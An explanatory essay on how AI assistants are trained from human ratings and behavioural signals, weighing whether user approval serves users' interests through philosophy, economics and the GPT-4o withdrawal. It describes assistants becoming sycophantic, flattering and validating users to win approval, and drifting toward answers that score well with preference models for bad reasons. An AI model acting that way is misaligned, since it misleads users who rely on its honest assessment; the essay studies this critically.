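# Training AI assistants on what users say they want: does approval track users' interests?

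## How assistants learn from what people prefer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary language. To build one, a company first trains a large language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then adjusts the model so that its answers suit the people who will use it. This second phase, called post-training, has relied heavily on human judgements of which answers are better. People disagree about whether assistants that learn from such judgements serve the people who give them, partly because they don't distinguish between several meanings of "preference".

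A woman might write a furious message to her brother about a loan he never repaid, then ask an assistant whether to send it. In answer A, the assistant tells her that she has every reason to be angry, that the message is clear, and that she should send it. In answer B, it asks what she hopes will happen once he has read it and suggests that she sleep on it.

That evening she may well like answer A better and press the thumbs-up button beneath it. Approval is a favourable judgement given on the spot. It is separate from what she does next, such as whether she sends the message and whether she opens the assistant again the next day. A month later, after reading her brother's reply, she may think quite differently about the advice, and a rating she gave then would be hindsight feedback. Even then, she could be wrong about how the advice affected her life, because she may never find out that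 he had been about to apologise.

Cases like hers turn up in real use. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week of December 2025. One group of about 50 cases involved people who had sent relatives, romantic interests or former partners messages that Claude drafted or coached. Many came back to say that they regretted it at once or that the words did not sound like them. The true number is probably higher, since someone who regrets a message a week later has little reason to return to the chat and say so. A language model wrote the descriptions of these cases, and the team noticed that such summaries did not always match the transcripts.

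Assistants learn from two kinds of evidence, which economists call stated and revealed preferences. A stated preference is what a person says she wants or likes when asked, as in a rating or a choice between two answers. A revealed preference is what an observer infers she wants from her behavior, such as continuing a conversation or renewing a subscription.

### From comparisons to a trained assistant

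The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Engineers train a model to produce answers that score highly with a second model, which predicts what people will prefer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application to language, used RLHF to improve summaries of Reddit posts. Two years later, OpenAI made RLHF the core of its chat models.

A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produced George W. Bush's name, then went on to Florida politics, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Engineers therefore begin by training the model on example exchanges until it reliably answers questions.

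Companies then collect comparisons, in which the model produces two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. They ask for comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The winning answer may still be wrong or even senseless, since it only has to be better than the other. If the assistant had offered the woman two versions of "send it", a rater could still have chosen between them, but the choice would have shown only which tone the rater preferred, not whether she should send the message. Some interfaces let raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer (Anthropic's early one had an eight-point scale), but the engineers still reduced those marks to a win or loss for training.

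The next step is to fit the preference model, which many papers call a reward model. This is usually a language model that engineers have altered so that it outputs a single number, a score *r*, for any answer to a given prompt. They fit the scores with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g = r(A) − r(B)

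For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the preference model gave to the rater's choice. Training adjusts the model's scores to make the average penalty as small as possible.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The average penalty is then −0.7 ln P − 0.3 ln(1 − P), which reaches its minimum when P is 0.7. Turning the formula round gives the gap between the two scores:

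g = ln(P / (1 − P)) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

An even split gives a gap of zero, and 90% agreement gives about 2.2. Only the gap has any meaning. Add 100 to both scores and every prediction stays the same, so a high score is no guarantee that an answer is good in absolute terms. (Real datasets rarely have enough raters on one prompt to yield a percentage. The preference model has to generalise from similar answers to other prompts.)

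The 0.85 doesn't show why the raters chose A. Some may have found it kinder, some may have liked that it was short, and some may have relatives who owe them money. The figure would also be the same whether everybody leaned mildly towards A or 70% were sure of A and 30% were sure it was a mistake. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents the formula as a way to accommodate a noisy or unreliable judge. On that reading, the minority votes are errors around one underlying truth. That seems fair for arithmetic, but it is doubtful for a message to an estranged brother, because the 30% may be judging from their experience of sending one.

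In the last step the engineers optimise the assistant against the preference model. The assistant generates answers, the preference model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the assistant's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Engineers hold this process back on purpose. The score is only a stand-in for what people want, and an assistant under enough pressure will drift towards answers that score well for bad reasons. The usual objective, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out, is to maximise the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A number τ (tau) sets the size of the penalty, and the problem has an exact solution:

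new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score / τ)

For the two answers above, assuming the starting model was equally likely to produce either, the optimised assistant gives answer A 70% of the time when τ is 1, which matches the raters. It gives answer A 84% of the time when τ is 0.5, and about 99.98% when τ is 0.1. Real training only approximates this exact solution, but it pushes in the same direction, so an answer that three in ten raters preferred can almost disappear from what users see. Training also uses the preference model as a target to optimise, although the model learned to rank pairs of answers. The 2023 survey warns that this mismatch can itself lead to worse behaviour.

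Some developers skip the separate preference model and train the assistant directly on the pairs of answers. Lambert treats this as a way to pursue the same objective with fewer resources. Like the preference model, this method doesn't capture why people preferred one answer to the other.

### Where the feedback comes from

Paid raters supplied most of the early comparisons, and companies still buy their work at a dollar or more per judgement. A rater has instructions, time, and no stake in the quarrel. Lambert, crediting the researcher John Schulman, asks whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. A separate judge may be less prone to reward sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user beyond what the facts or merits warrant, but knows nothing about the brother. Neither judge finds out what happened after the message was sent. Human raters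 in general also tend to favour long answers and familiar formatting.

The main advantage of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is that they come from the person with the actual problem. But they are voluntary, so a company hears only from users who bother. In the Claude feedback that Sharma and colleagues examined, each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody could know how the same user would have rated a different answer. Conversations in which users voiced regret over something they had done on the assistant's advice received markedly fewer thumbs-up than average, so ratings can reflect hindsight when the user returns to the same chat. A rating given before the user sees how the advice turned out records only approval.

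Companies can also log what users do, such as whether someone asks for a new answer, keeps chatting or comes back the next day. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained models to predict such reactions, including whether a user will continue the conversation within ten minutes. Behavioural data is plentiful and covers the many people who never rate anything, but it can be ambiguous. If the woman goes on typing after answer A, she may be enjoying the support, or she may be repeating a question that the assistant missed. Lambert lists repeated questions, closed tabs and time on a page among the measures that developers may adopt without asking how they interact with the product. He also cites work in development economics on the gap between what a person chose and whether it was better than the alternative. Engagement, meaning how often, how long or how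 intensively people use a product, shows what they chose, but it takes a further argument to show that they benefited.

An A/B test is the closest method here to an experiment. The company gives different versions of the assistant to different groups of users and compares the results. If it assigns users at random, it can learn what the change caused, which ratings alone cannot show, but only for the outcomes it measures. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and these looked good for the GPT-4o update that it released and withdrew in April 2025. Suppose an assistant that favours answer A causes more family rifts. The test would reveal this only if somebody asked the users about their families, and asked late enough. Meta's tests ran for seven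 days, so they could miss rifts that took longer to develop.

The remaining source of feedback is other AI systems. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a language model picks whichever of two answers better fits a principle from a written list. More recent work uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria for one particular prompt, some of them compulsory and some a matter of degree. A rubric for the woman's question might award points for asking what she wants the message to achieve and deduct them for claims about her brother's motives. Writing the criteria down in advance supplies the reasons that the 0.85 lacked. AI feedback also costs less than a cent per judgement, by Lambert's estimate. However, the grader still has only the text and the written principles or criteria, so it cannot observe how anything turned out, and any mistake in them will recur in every judgement.

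Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI judgements are consistent but heavily biased. He seems right about AI graders, and he cites evidence that language models favour their own answers. His claim about people is harder to reconcile with his own list of human failings, which includes sycophancy. Human raters are heavily biased when judging whether flattery did anyone any good, and users share that bias, so ratings from users will not expose it.

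### How companies mix the signals

Human ratings are no longer the only source of training feedback, and in some areas they are no longer the main one. For mathematics and code, developers now reward answers that a program can check. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3, a model with an unusually open recipe, first on about a million example exchanges, then on about a million preference pairs, and finally with reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 prompts with checkable results. For several 2026 models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, engineers also train separate specialist models and then use them all to teach a single final model.

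No program can check whether the woman should send her message, so training for personal advice still depends on preference data, on AI graders with a written specification, or on both. Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback "continues to play a central role". Lambert reports that leading companies regard their human data as a competitive advantage, but he says that nobody outside knows the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models. Published specifications help a little because they show what a company intends, but they don't show how much effort it put into making the assistant comply.

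OpenAI says that during reinforcement learning it asks whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its Model Spec (its published description of intended behaviour) and to users' liking, and that the relative weights of these criteria shape the result. In an invented example, a grader with a specification scores answer B 0.6 higher than answer A, while a model of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores A 0.85 higher than B. If engineers count the ratings model at half weight, B wins by 0.175. If they count it at full weight, A wins by 0.25, even though both sets of scores are unchanged.

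### What would count as serving her

Somebody has to choose those weights, and it is hard to choose well without some idea of what the assistant is for. The obvious answer is that it should serve the user's interests, meaning whatever makes her life go better for her. Philosophers have long disagreed about what that is. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit sorted their answers into three families, a division philosophers still use.

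Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. The classic source is Jeremy Bentham, who thought one could in principle add the two up. For a hedonist, the relief of sending the message counts in its favour, and every awkward family gathering that follows counts against it. A thumbs-up reflects only one moment of that total. The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give anyone a lifetime of convincing and delightful illusions. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about something besides how their lives feel.

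Desire theories hold that a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants. They fit preference training less closely than they appear to. Her desire is satisfied only if the world is the way she wants it to be, regardless of how she feels. If she wants her brother's respect and he only pretends to give it, her desire is unsatisfied even if she is pleased. Her desires can also conflict, as when she wants to hurt her brother tonight but also wants him at her wedding. Many desire theorists therefore count only her reflective preferences, which are what she would want after learning the relevant facts and consequences and thinking them over. Parfit raised a different worry. If a person wants a sick stranger to recover but never hears of him again, it would be odd to say that his recovery made her own life better.

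Objective list theories hold that some things, commonly including close relationships, knowledge and achievement, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Here, repairing her relationship with her brother may benefit her even if she has stopped caring about it. Critics ask who gets to write the list, and this question is more pressing when the writer is a company with millions of users. But the theory justifies less interference than it first appears to, because most lists include running one's own life, and an assistant that steered her away from sending the message would take away some of that.

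People who share one of these accounts can still disagree about how to train an assistant. Some think users' own choices should decide, since users know their lives better than any company does. Others would replace users' immediate preferences with their reflective ones, meaning how they would judge the advice if they knew the facts. Still others think assistants should aim directly at wellbeing, or at fulfilling the duties of a role such as doctor or teacher.

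Much of the dispute is about facts. One question is whether users fare better with the answers they approve of. If they nearly always do, the three views lead to much the same assistant. Other questions are what happens to a model when a company trains it on user approval, and how commercial goals affect what the company trains it to do. Assistants may also change the preferences they learn from. A year of answers like A might leave the woman wanting nothing else from an assistant, and her ratings would then be sincere.

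## The view that users' own choices should decide

On this view, if the woman with the furious message likes answer A, she should have an assistant that gives answers like A. The assistant may warn her if the company thinks she is about to make a mistake, but the company should not decide what is good for her.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want a different target for personal advice, but they fairly state the practical case for training on users' preferences. It produces assistants that most people find usable and agreeable. A company that put long-term wellbeing first might produce an assistant that feels intrusive or preachy, and people would stop using it. Companies therefore have a reason to follow users' choices whether or not the choices are wise. There are also reasons to think that companies ought to follow them, and the best-known statement of these is John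 Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859).

### Knowledge, entitlement and neutrality

Mill argued that an ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders who interfere have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, or true in general but wrong for her. The woman knows whether her brother shrugs off harsh words or broods on them, and whether she has already tried asking nicely. A developer knows none of this and has to set one policy for hundreds of millions of people. If it trains the assistant to recommend waiting a night before sending an angry message, the assistant may give that advice to someone who has already held hers back for two years.

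This argument supports deferring to users only where they have the better information. The woman knows her brother better than the assistant does, but she has no special knowledge of how often such messages end in a rift, or of whether the assistant praises every draft it sees.

A separate argument applies even when the user is wrong. Mill thought that a person of ordinary sense should run her life in her own way because it is her own way, even if someone else could design a better one. By that reasoning, proof that the message would end badly wouldn't entitle anyone to stop her from sending it. Mill allowed other people to reason with her, and even to plead, but he objected to compulsion. So answer B's suggestion to wait is compatible with *On Liberty*, as long as the assistant then helps her send the message if she still wants to. Refusing to help would be harder to defend, and so would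 quietly writing something gentler than she had asked for. Complaints about paternalistic assistants often don't distinguish between advising the user, refusing her request and secretly changing what she asked for.

The last argument is that every alternative target reflects somebody else's values. To train an assistant for wellbeing, a company must first choose among rival accounts of wellbeing. Anderson and colleagues accept this worry. They propose that users opt in to such an assistant, but concede that the defaults, labels and wording would still steer people.

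Training on approval isn't neutral either, because somebody chose the raters, wrote their instructions and set the weights. Approval therefore still reflects other people's values, though users may be able to contest those values more easily. A user who dislikes the advice can rate it down or go elsewhere. Her one rating will hardly register among millions, so her influence depends mostly on being able to leave.

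### Sugden's argument from opportunity

This view assumes that there is such a thing as what the user wants. If a user prefers answer A at midnight and answer B at breakfast, it isn't obvious which choice should decide. Behavioural economists have found many such reversals, and some conclude that governments should correct people's choices. In *The community of advantage* (2019), the economist Robert Sugden summarises his book, which accepts these findings but argues against that conclusion.

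Sugden starts by asking whom economists are advising. They usually write as if for a benevolent planner, who could act on the advice whether or not the people affected agreed. Sugden instead addresses citizens as individuals looking for agreements that benefit each of them. Such an adviser can't recommend a rule to a citizen because it will do her good against her will. In Sugden's words, a paternalistic proposal "is not properly addressed", because anyone who wants to prevent her from making a bad choice should be talking to her rather than to a self-appointed guardian.

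Sugden thinks an adviser should base recommendations on people's opportunities rather than their preferences. He doesn't try to work out what people would prefer if they made no errors, because he thinks there is no psychological evidence for an "inner rational agent" with a consistent set of preferences. His analogy, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, is a 30-year-old choosing a pension plan. She has no idea whether at 75 she will want to spend the money on a cruise, on nursing care or on stray dogs. A bigger pension is still better for her than a smaller one, and a financial adviser can tell her so without any view about how she ought to spend it.

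This leads him to the Individual Opportunity Criterion, under which each person is better off, from her own point of view, with more opportunity than with less. The opportunities include chances to change her mind. A person can accept the criterion without believing that her preferences are consistent, so nobody has to decide whether the midnight choice or the breakfast choice was the real one.

However, one person's opportunities depend on what other people are willing to do, so nobody can promise the woman an assistant that no one will build. Sugden therefore adds an Interactive Opportunity Criterion. Roughly, people together should have as much opportunity as possible to make any voluntary deals they might want. "Might" covers any preferences that someone could plausibly have, even if nobody has them now.

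He then shows that a competitive market in equilibrium meets this standard. An earlier version, *The Opportunity Criterion* (Sugden, 2004), models rational traders who compete for profit by dealing with consumers who aren't rational. Roughly, if some group could gain from an exchange that nobody is offering, a trader can make money by offering it. Each person can then get what she wants, when she wants it, if she is willing to give up enough to induce somebody to supply it.

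Sugden acknowledges that this describes a highly idealised economy, and he supports rules against cartels and the abuse of monopoly power. The market for AI assistants has a few large suppliers, so his theorem does not show that they behave well.

His argument supports offering users a wide range of options, but it doesn't imply that a company should train on thumbs-up ratings. When training nearly eliminates an answer that a minority preferred, those users have lost something by Sugden's standard, even if average approval went up. Someone who takes him seriously should care less about maximising approval than about how many different assistants people can get and how easily they can adjust them or switch between them. "Let users decide" can mean either maximising approval or widening choice, and these policies lead to different results whenever users disagree.

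### What people have chosen so far

The early success of training on human choices gave this view much of its practical appeal. In 2022 Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI published *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced InstructGPT. They tuned versions of GPT-3 on example answers and comparisons from about 40 contractors, mostly using prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI. Raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to those of the largest GPT-3 model, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred the tuned one about 85% of the time.

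That result is old, and nobody disputes that the method made models far more useful. It supports the argument from knowledge, since the developers could not have written down everything that made one answer better than another, and the raters' choices supplied that information. But the raters were contractors, not the customers who had written the prompts. They were also mostly judging whether a model had done what the prompt asked, which a careful reader can usually tell immediately. The untuned GPT-3 often produced text that didn't even attempt the task, so the raters' preference for the tuned models is very weak evidence that people can recognise good advice about their families.

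Economists have more recently tried to put a dollar value on what users get from AI tools. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed American users in July 2025 and March 2026. They asked each person whether she would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for one month, starting the next morning, in return for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They used the share of people who accepted each amount to estimate a curve showing how many users would keep access at any level of compensation.

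The median, the amount at which half of users would accept, was about $11 a month in March 2026, up from about $3 the previous summer (the paper gives both $3.39 and $2.27 for 2025). The mean was $124.50, up from $98. Multiplying the mean by 115 million users and twelve months gives a benefit of $172 billion a year to American consumers. For comparison, the paper cites an estimate of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer revenue from such tools in 2025. By July 2026 the annual benefit had reached $183 billion, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a page that tracks these surveys. This rise came from growth in the number of users, as the value per person had fallen slightly since March.

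The median user would give up all her AI tools for the price of a modest lunch, but about 12% refused even $500. The calculation counts these people at exactly $500, so if 12% of all users would refuse, they account for at least $60 of the $124.50 mean.

The researchers warn that people may not do what they say they would do in such surveys, that an online sample may be unusually keen on technology, and that they have not accounted for harms such as "digital addiction". Addiction can raise a valuation without any benefit to the user, since a smoker would also want a good deal of money to go a month without cigarettes. Frequency of use was the strongest predictor of valuation in the study, with regular users' median about $37 higher than infrequent users'. Regular users may have learned what the tools are worth, or they may have formed a habit, and the survey can't separate the two. The survey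 also asked about giving up AI tools altogether, so a user who wouldn't part with hers for $500 might still have been better off with one that flattered her less.

A defender of choice can accept most of this and still argue that critics carry the burden of proof. Millions of adults say they value something most of them get for free, and a critic who thinks they are mistaken needs more evidence than the possibility of a mistake.

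### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model and withdrew several older ones, including GPT-4o, which many users had chosen. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) described the loss of GPT-4o as the biggest single complaint when OpenAI's staff took questions on Reddit. In an update that Willison (2025) quoted on 8 August, OpenAI promised that Plus subscribers could keep using the model, and said it would "watch usage" in deciding how long to offer it.

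OpenAI restored GPT-4o for all paying users on 12 August, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed the model again. On 15 August OpenAI also made GPT-5's default manner warmer, with small acknowledgements such as "Good question", because users had found it too reserved. The company said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

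GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* confirm that it did. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using it in custom assistants they had built until 3 April.

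Many of the protesters described a bereavement. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed 1,482 posts from the first protest, and The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* compares the grief she found to mourning a dead friend. IANS's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o* reports that more than 33% of the posts described the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22% as a companion. These posts came from a protest hashtag, so the percentages don't show how typical users felt. TechRadar's *'I'm grieving': OpenAI has switched off ChatGPT-4o* (2026) quotes a Reddit user who wrote "I'm grieving" in February. Others complained of an "emotional and creative collapse" without the older models. More than 21,000 people signed a petition. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026)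 called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and accused OpenAI of failing to give the notice it had promised.

OpenAI replied that it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed time to move their work, particularly creative work, and because they preferred the model's warmth and conversational style. It said it had then used their feedback in building GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and had given users a choice of styles such as "Friendly", with separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It acknowledged that losing GPT-4o would frustrate some people, but said that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2 and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

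That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI gave no absolute number and didn't say which users it had counted. It reported more than 700 million weekly users in its September 2025 release notes, and 0.1% of 700 million is 700,000 people, but the true figure could be well below that if OpenAI counted only daily users. More importantly, when GPT-4o returned in August, only paying users could choose it. If the percentage covers all users, most of them didn't have that choice. GPT-5 had also become the default, so users who never opened the menu counted towards the newer models without having chosen them.

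Both sides can say they are defending users. The protesters could point to people who had compared the two models, chosen the older one and paid for access to it. OpenAI could point to the much larger number who used the newer models, and to changes it had made because users asked for them. There was also a safety case for removal. Small (2026), in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*, reported that OpenAI faced several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned GPT-4o, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recalled earlier criticism that a version of the model was sycophantic. OpenAI's announcement didn't mention the lawsuits, so outsiders can't tell how much they influenced the decision. Perhaps GPT-4o served the people most attached to it worst. Their distress doesn't settle the matter, because people also grieve the loss of things that were bad for them.

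*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of OpenAI's GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, tested part of the protesters' complaint. It scored 2,100 answers to 14 emotionally difficult scenarios and found no statistically detectable difference in empathy between the models. This is some evidence that users were wrong about what they had lost. But GPT-5-mini is smaller than the models that replaced GPT-4o in most people's chats, and a clinical scoring guide may miss what people liked. A defender of choice would add that the woman who prefers the old model doesn't have to be right about why she prefers it.

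By Sugden's criterion, it doesn't matter how few people want something if they are willing to pay enough for somebody to supply it. The 0.1% figure therefore doesn't justify removing GPT-4o. But keeping an old model running costs money, and OpenAI published neither the running cost nor a price at which GPT-4o could have stayed. Without those figures, nobody can say whether the users who lost it would have covered its full cost.

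Sugden also argues that trading partners should respect each other's normal expectations about how the deal will turn out. By that standard, fifteen days was short after a promise of plenty of notice. OpenAI later gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3.

### Where the view is weakest

People sometimes choose on the basis of false beliefs. The woman may take "you should send it" for an honest assessment when the assistant would have said much the same about any draft. Mill argued that a bystander may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is only a risk and there is time to warn him, the bystander should do so and let him decide. With assistants there is nearly always time for a warning, so Mill's followers would have the company tell users plainly how it trained the assistant and where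 the assistant tends to flatter.

Sugden goes a little further. Most people admit that they don't read the small print when they renew their insurance, and he thinks someone who admits this can reasonably welcome a regulator that forces insurers to display the important clauses. He doesn't extend this to rules that make carmakers build more efficient cars because buyers supposedly neglect fuel costs, unless the buyers agree that they do. By the same reasoning, a user who knows that praise sways her could endorse training against sycophancy without anybody overruling her. This seems to me the best way to justify a more candid assistant while respecting users' choices, though it doesn't apply to a user who is sure that flattery has no effect on her.

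Defenders also argue that a user who finds out her assistant flatters her can switch to a competitor. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the average respondent already used 2.6 AI products. But she has to notice the flattery first, and the competitor may have trained on the same sort of ratings. The option to switch didn't help the GPT-4o protesters much either, because no other company could sell them GPT-4o.

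People sometimes want help resisting their own choices. Someone may keep going back to an assistant for reassurance at two in the morning and wish she didn't. Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo, in *Taking psychology seriously*, argue that people need a sense of competence and control over their lives as well as opportunity. Sugden answers that a person who values control can use her opportunities to pursue it, as she can with health. But he concedes that his book said little about people who recognise their own lapses of self-control, apart from "a perhaps too casual scepticism" about how common they are.

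The natural reply is to let users set the limits themselves. ChatGPT's users can pick a cooler personality or turn down the warmth. Parents can set quiet hours on a teenager's linked account, and an adult who could do the same on her own account would gain an option. But a setting she can reverse in ten seconds won't stop her at two in the morning, and one she can't reverse takes away the chance to change her mind, which Sugden counted among her opportunities. He has no neat way of ranking the two. Someone who cares about choice can still say that the user should decide whether to lock the setting.

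Settings also work only within limits the company sets. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec that discourages language likely to foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. It gave the section the highest level of authority, which no user can override. An adult who wants a companion and understands the risks can choose "Friendly", but she can't switch off that rule. A strict anti-paternalist should object to the rule, even though many people would think it sensible.

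The brother's case is different because he chose nothing. He can't rate the message or cancel an account, and the company can't learn from his sister's approval how the message affected him. Mill's principle gives people authority over their own lives but allows society to step in when they harm others, so it doesn't protect her here as it does elsewhere. Sugden also admits that his book did not consider how one person's wider choices might directly change other people's sense of control over their own lives, for instance when new habits spread through a town.

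Defenders reply that laws and general safety rules should deal with harm to others, and that within those rules an assistant is a tool, like a pen, and shouldn't take the brother's side. That is persuasive for a message she wrote herself and wanted help spelling. It is less persuasive for answer A, where the assistant, unlike a pen, tells her that she has every reason to be angry.

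## The view that reflective preferences should replace immediate ones

People who hold this view agree that an assistant should give users what they want, but think developers ask users at the wrong time. The woman's thumbs-up at midnight records what she wants while she is furious. If on reflection she would prefer answer B, an assistant trained on her midnight ratings fails her by her own standards.

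This view is appealing because the values come from users themselves. But reflective preferences are hypothetical, so a company can't log them as it logs clicks. Someone has to estimate them, and the result depends heavily on the method.

### What an informed person would want

The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic statement of the view in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). He held that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for her, but he distinguished her manifest preferences from her true ones. Her manifest preferences are the ones her behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to choosing rationally.

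The woman's manifest preference is to send the message. Suppose her brother lost his job in the spring, has told nobody, and has been saving to repay her. If she knew this and had thought about it overnight, she would probably not want to send it, so answer B serves her true preference. If he had instead spent the money on a holiday, full information might make her angrier, and her true preference might be to send something harsher. Nothing in Harsanyi's definition guarantees that reflection makes people gentler, though people who appeal to reflection often assume it does.

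Harsanyi also refused to count antisocial preferences, such as malice and envy, towards the social good. If the woman still wanted to hurt her brother after learning everything, Harsanyi would exclude that wish on moral grounds, even though it was truly hers. A company that trained its assistant to resist such wishes might be right, but it couldn't claim to be giving her what she really wanted.

The philosopher Peter Railton changed the question slightly in two 1986 papers, *Moral Realism* and *Facts and Values*. He asked what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual, uninformed self to want, which can differ from what the informed version wants for herself. The fully informed woman already knows why her brother hasn't paid, so she doesn't want to ask him. But she would want her actual self to ask, having no other way to find out. She might also be calm enough to discuss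 the loan by phone, yet advise her actual self to write, knowing that a call would end in shouting.

Railton's version suits an assistant better, because the assistant is also advising someone who lacks some of the facts. But neither philosopher tells developers how to identify these preferences, so in practice developers have to settle for asking users at a time when they are likely to judge better. They can ask people in advance what they want to do later, ask about content when people aren't scrolling through it, or ask after people have seen some of the consequences. Each method meets only part of Harsanyi's definition.

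### Why more use can accompany less benefit

A company can misread its users' behaviour even if it only wants to make them happy. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied the bowl of potato chips and refills it, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

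Their mathematical model describes a person looking through posts or videos one at a time. It divides her into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is in front of her, and a deliberate self, which looks ahead. After each item, the impulsive self is hooked with probability *p*. If it is hooked, she goes straight on to the next item. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.

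Each item is worth *v* on average to the user's deliberate self until it has had enough, and nothing after that. After each item, it still wants more with probability *q*. Each item also takes time that the user could have spent elsewhere, which is worth *W*.

A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts for an average of 1/(1 − q) items, and each brings the deliberate self a net gain of v − W. In the second, the deliberate self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going for an average of p/(1 − p) further items, each of which costs W. Adding the phases together gives:

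average items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the deliberate self foresees this and she doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose W is 1, v is 2 and q is 0.8. The deliberate self then wants five items on average and gains one unit from each. Here is what happens as the company makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else:

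| Moreishness (p) | Average items viewed | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Use almost doubles while the benefit falls by four-fifths. At 0.9, a session would average 14 items and leave her four units worse off, so she would stay away. The company would see its numbers improve every month until she abruptly deleted the app.

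Suppose the company had instead improved its content, so that p stayed at 0 and q rose to 0.875. She would again view eight items on average, but the benefit would be 8 rather than 2. The company can't tell from session length alone which of these it has achieved.

Moreish content isn't always bad for her either. If it is also more valuable, for example if v = 2 + 0.8p, the benefit rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 5 at p = 0.75. A developer who removed everything people found hard to put down would remove some content they were glad to have seen.

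The model describes feeds, whereas an assistant's user usually has to type something to continue, which gives her deliberate self more chances to step in. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that only the deliberate self's benefit counts as the user's benefit, and the economists who object to this approach reject that assumption.

A company could look at visits rather than session length, since in the model only the deliberate self decides whether to open the app. But the model leaves out habit. If using an app today makes someone want it more tomorrow, their return visits may reflect habit as much as considered choice.

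### What people choose in advance

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested for both habit and lapses of self-control. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and had them install an app that recorded their phone use. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants said they found especially tempting.

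The researchers gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. Changes took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override a limit on the spot. Although nobody paid them to use the tool, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept using those limits into the final weeks of the experiment. The tool cut use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to it.

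Sugden doubted that people often recognise their own lapses of self-control, but most of these participants evidently did, and they accepted limits that they couldn't lift in a moment of weakness. They chose the limits themselves, so the researchers didn't have to decide how much Instagram was good for anyone.

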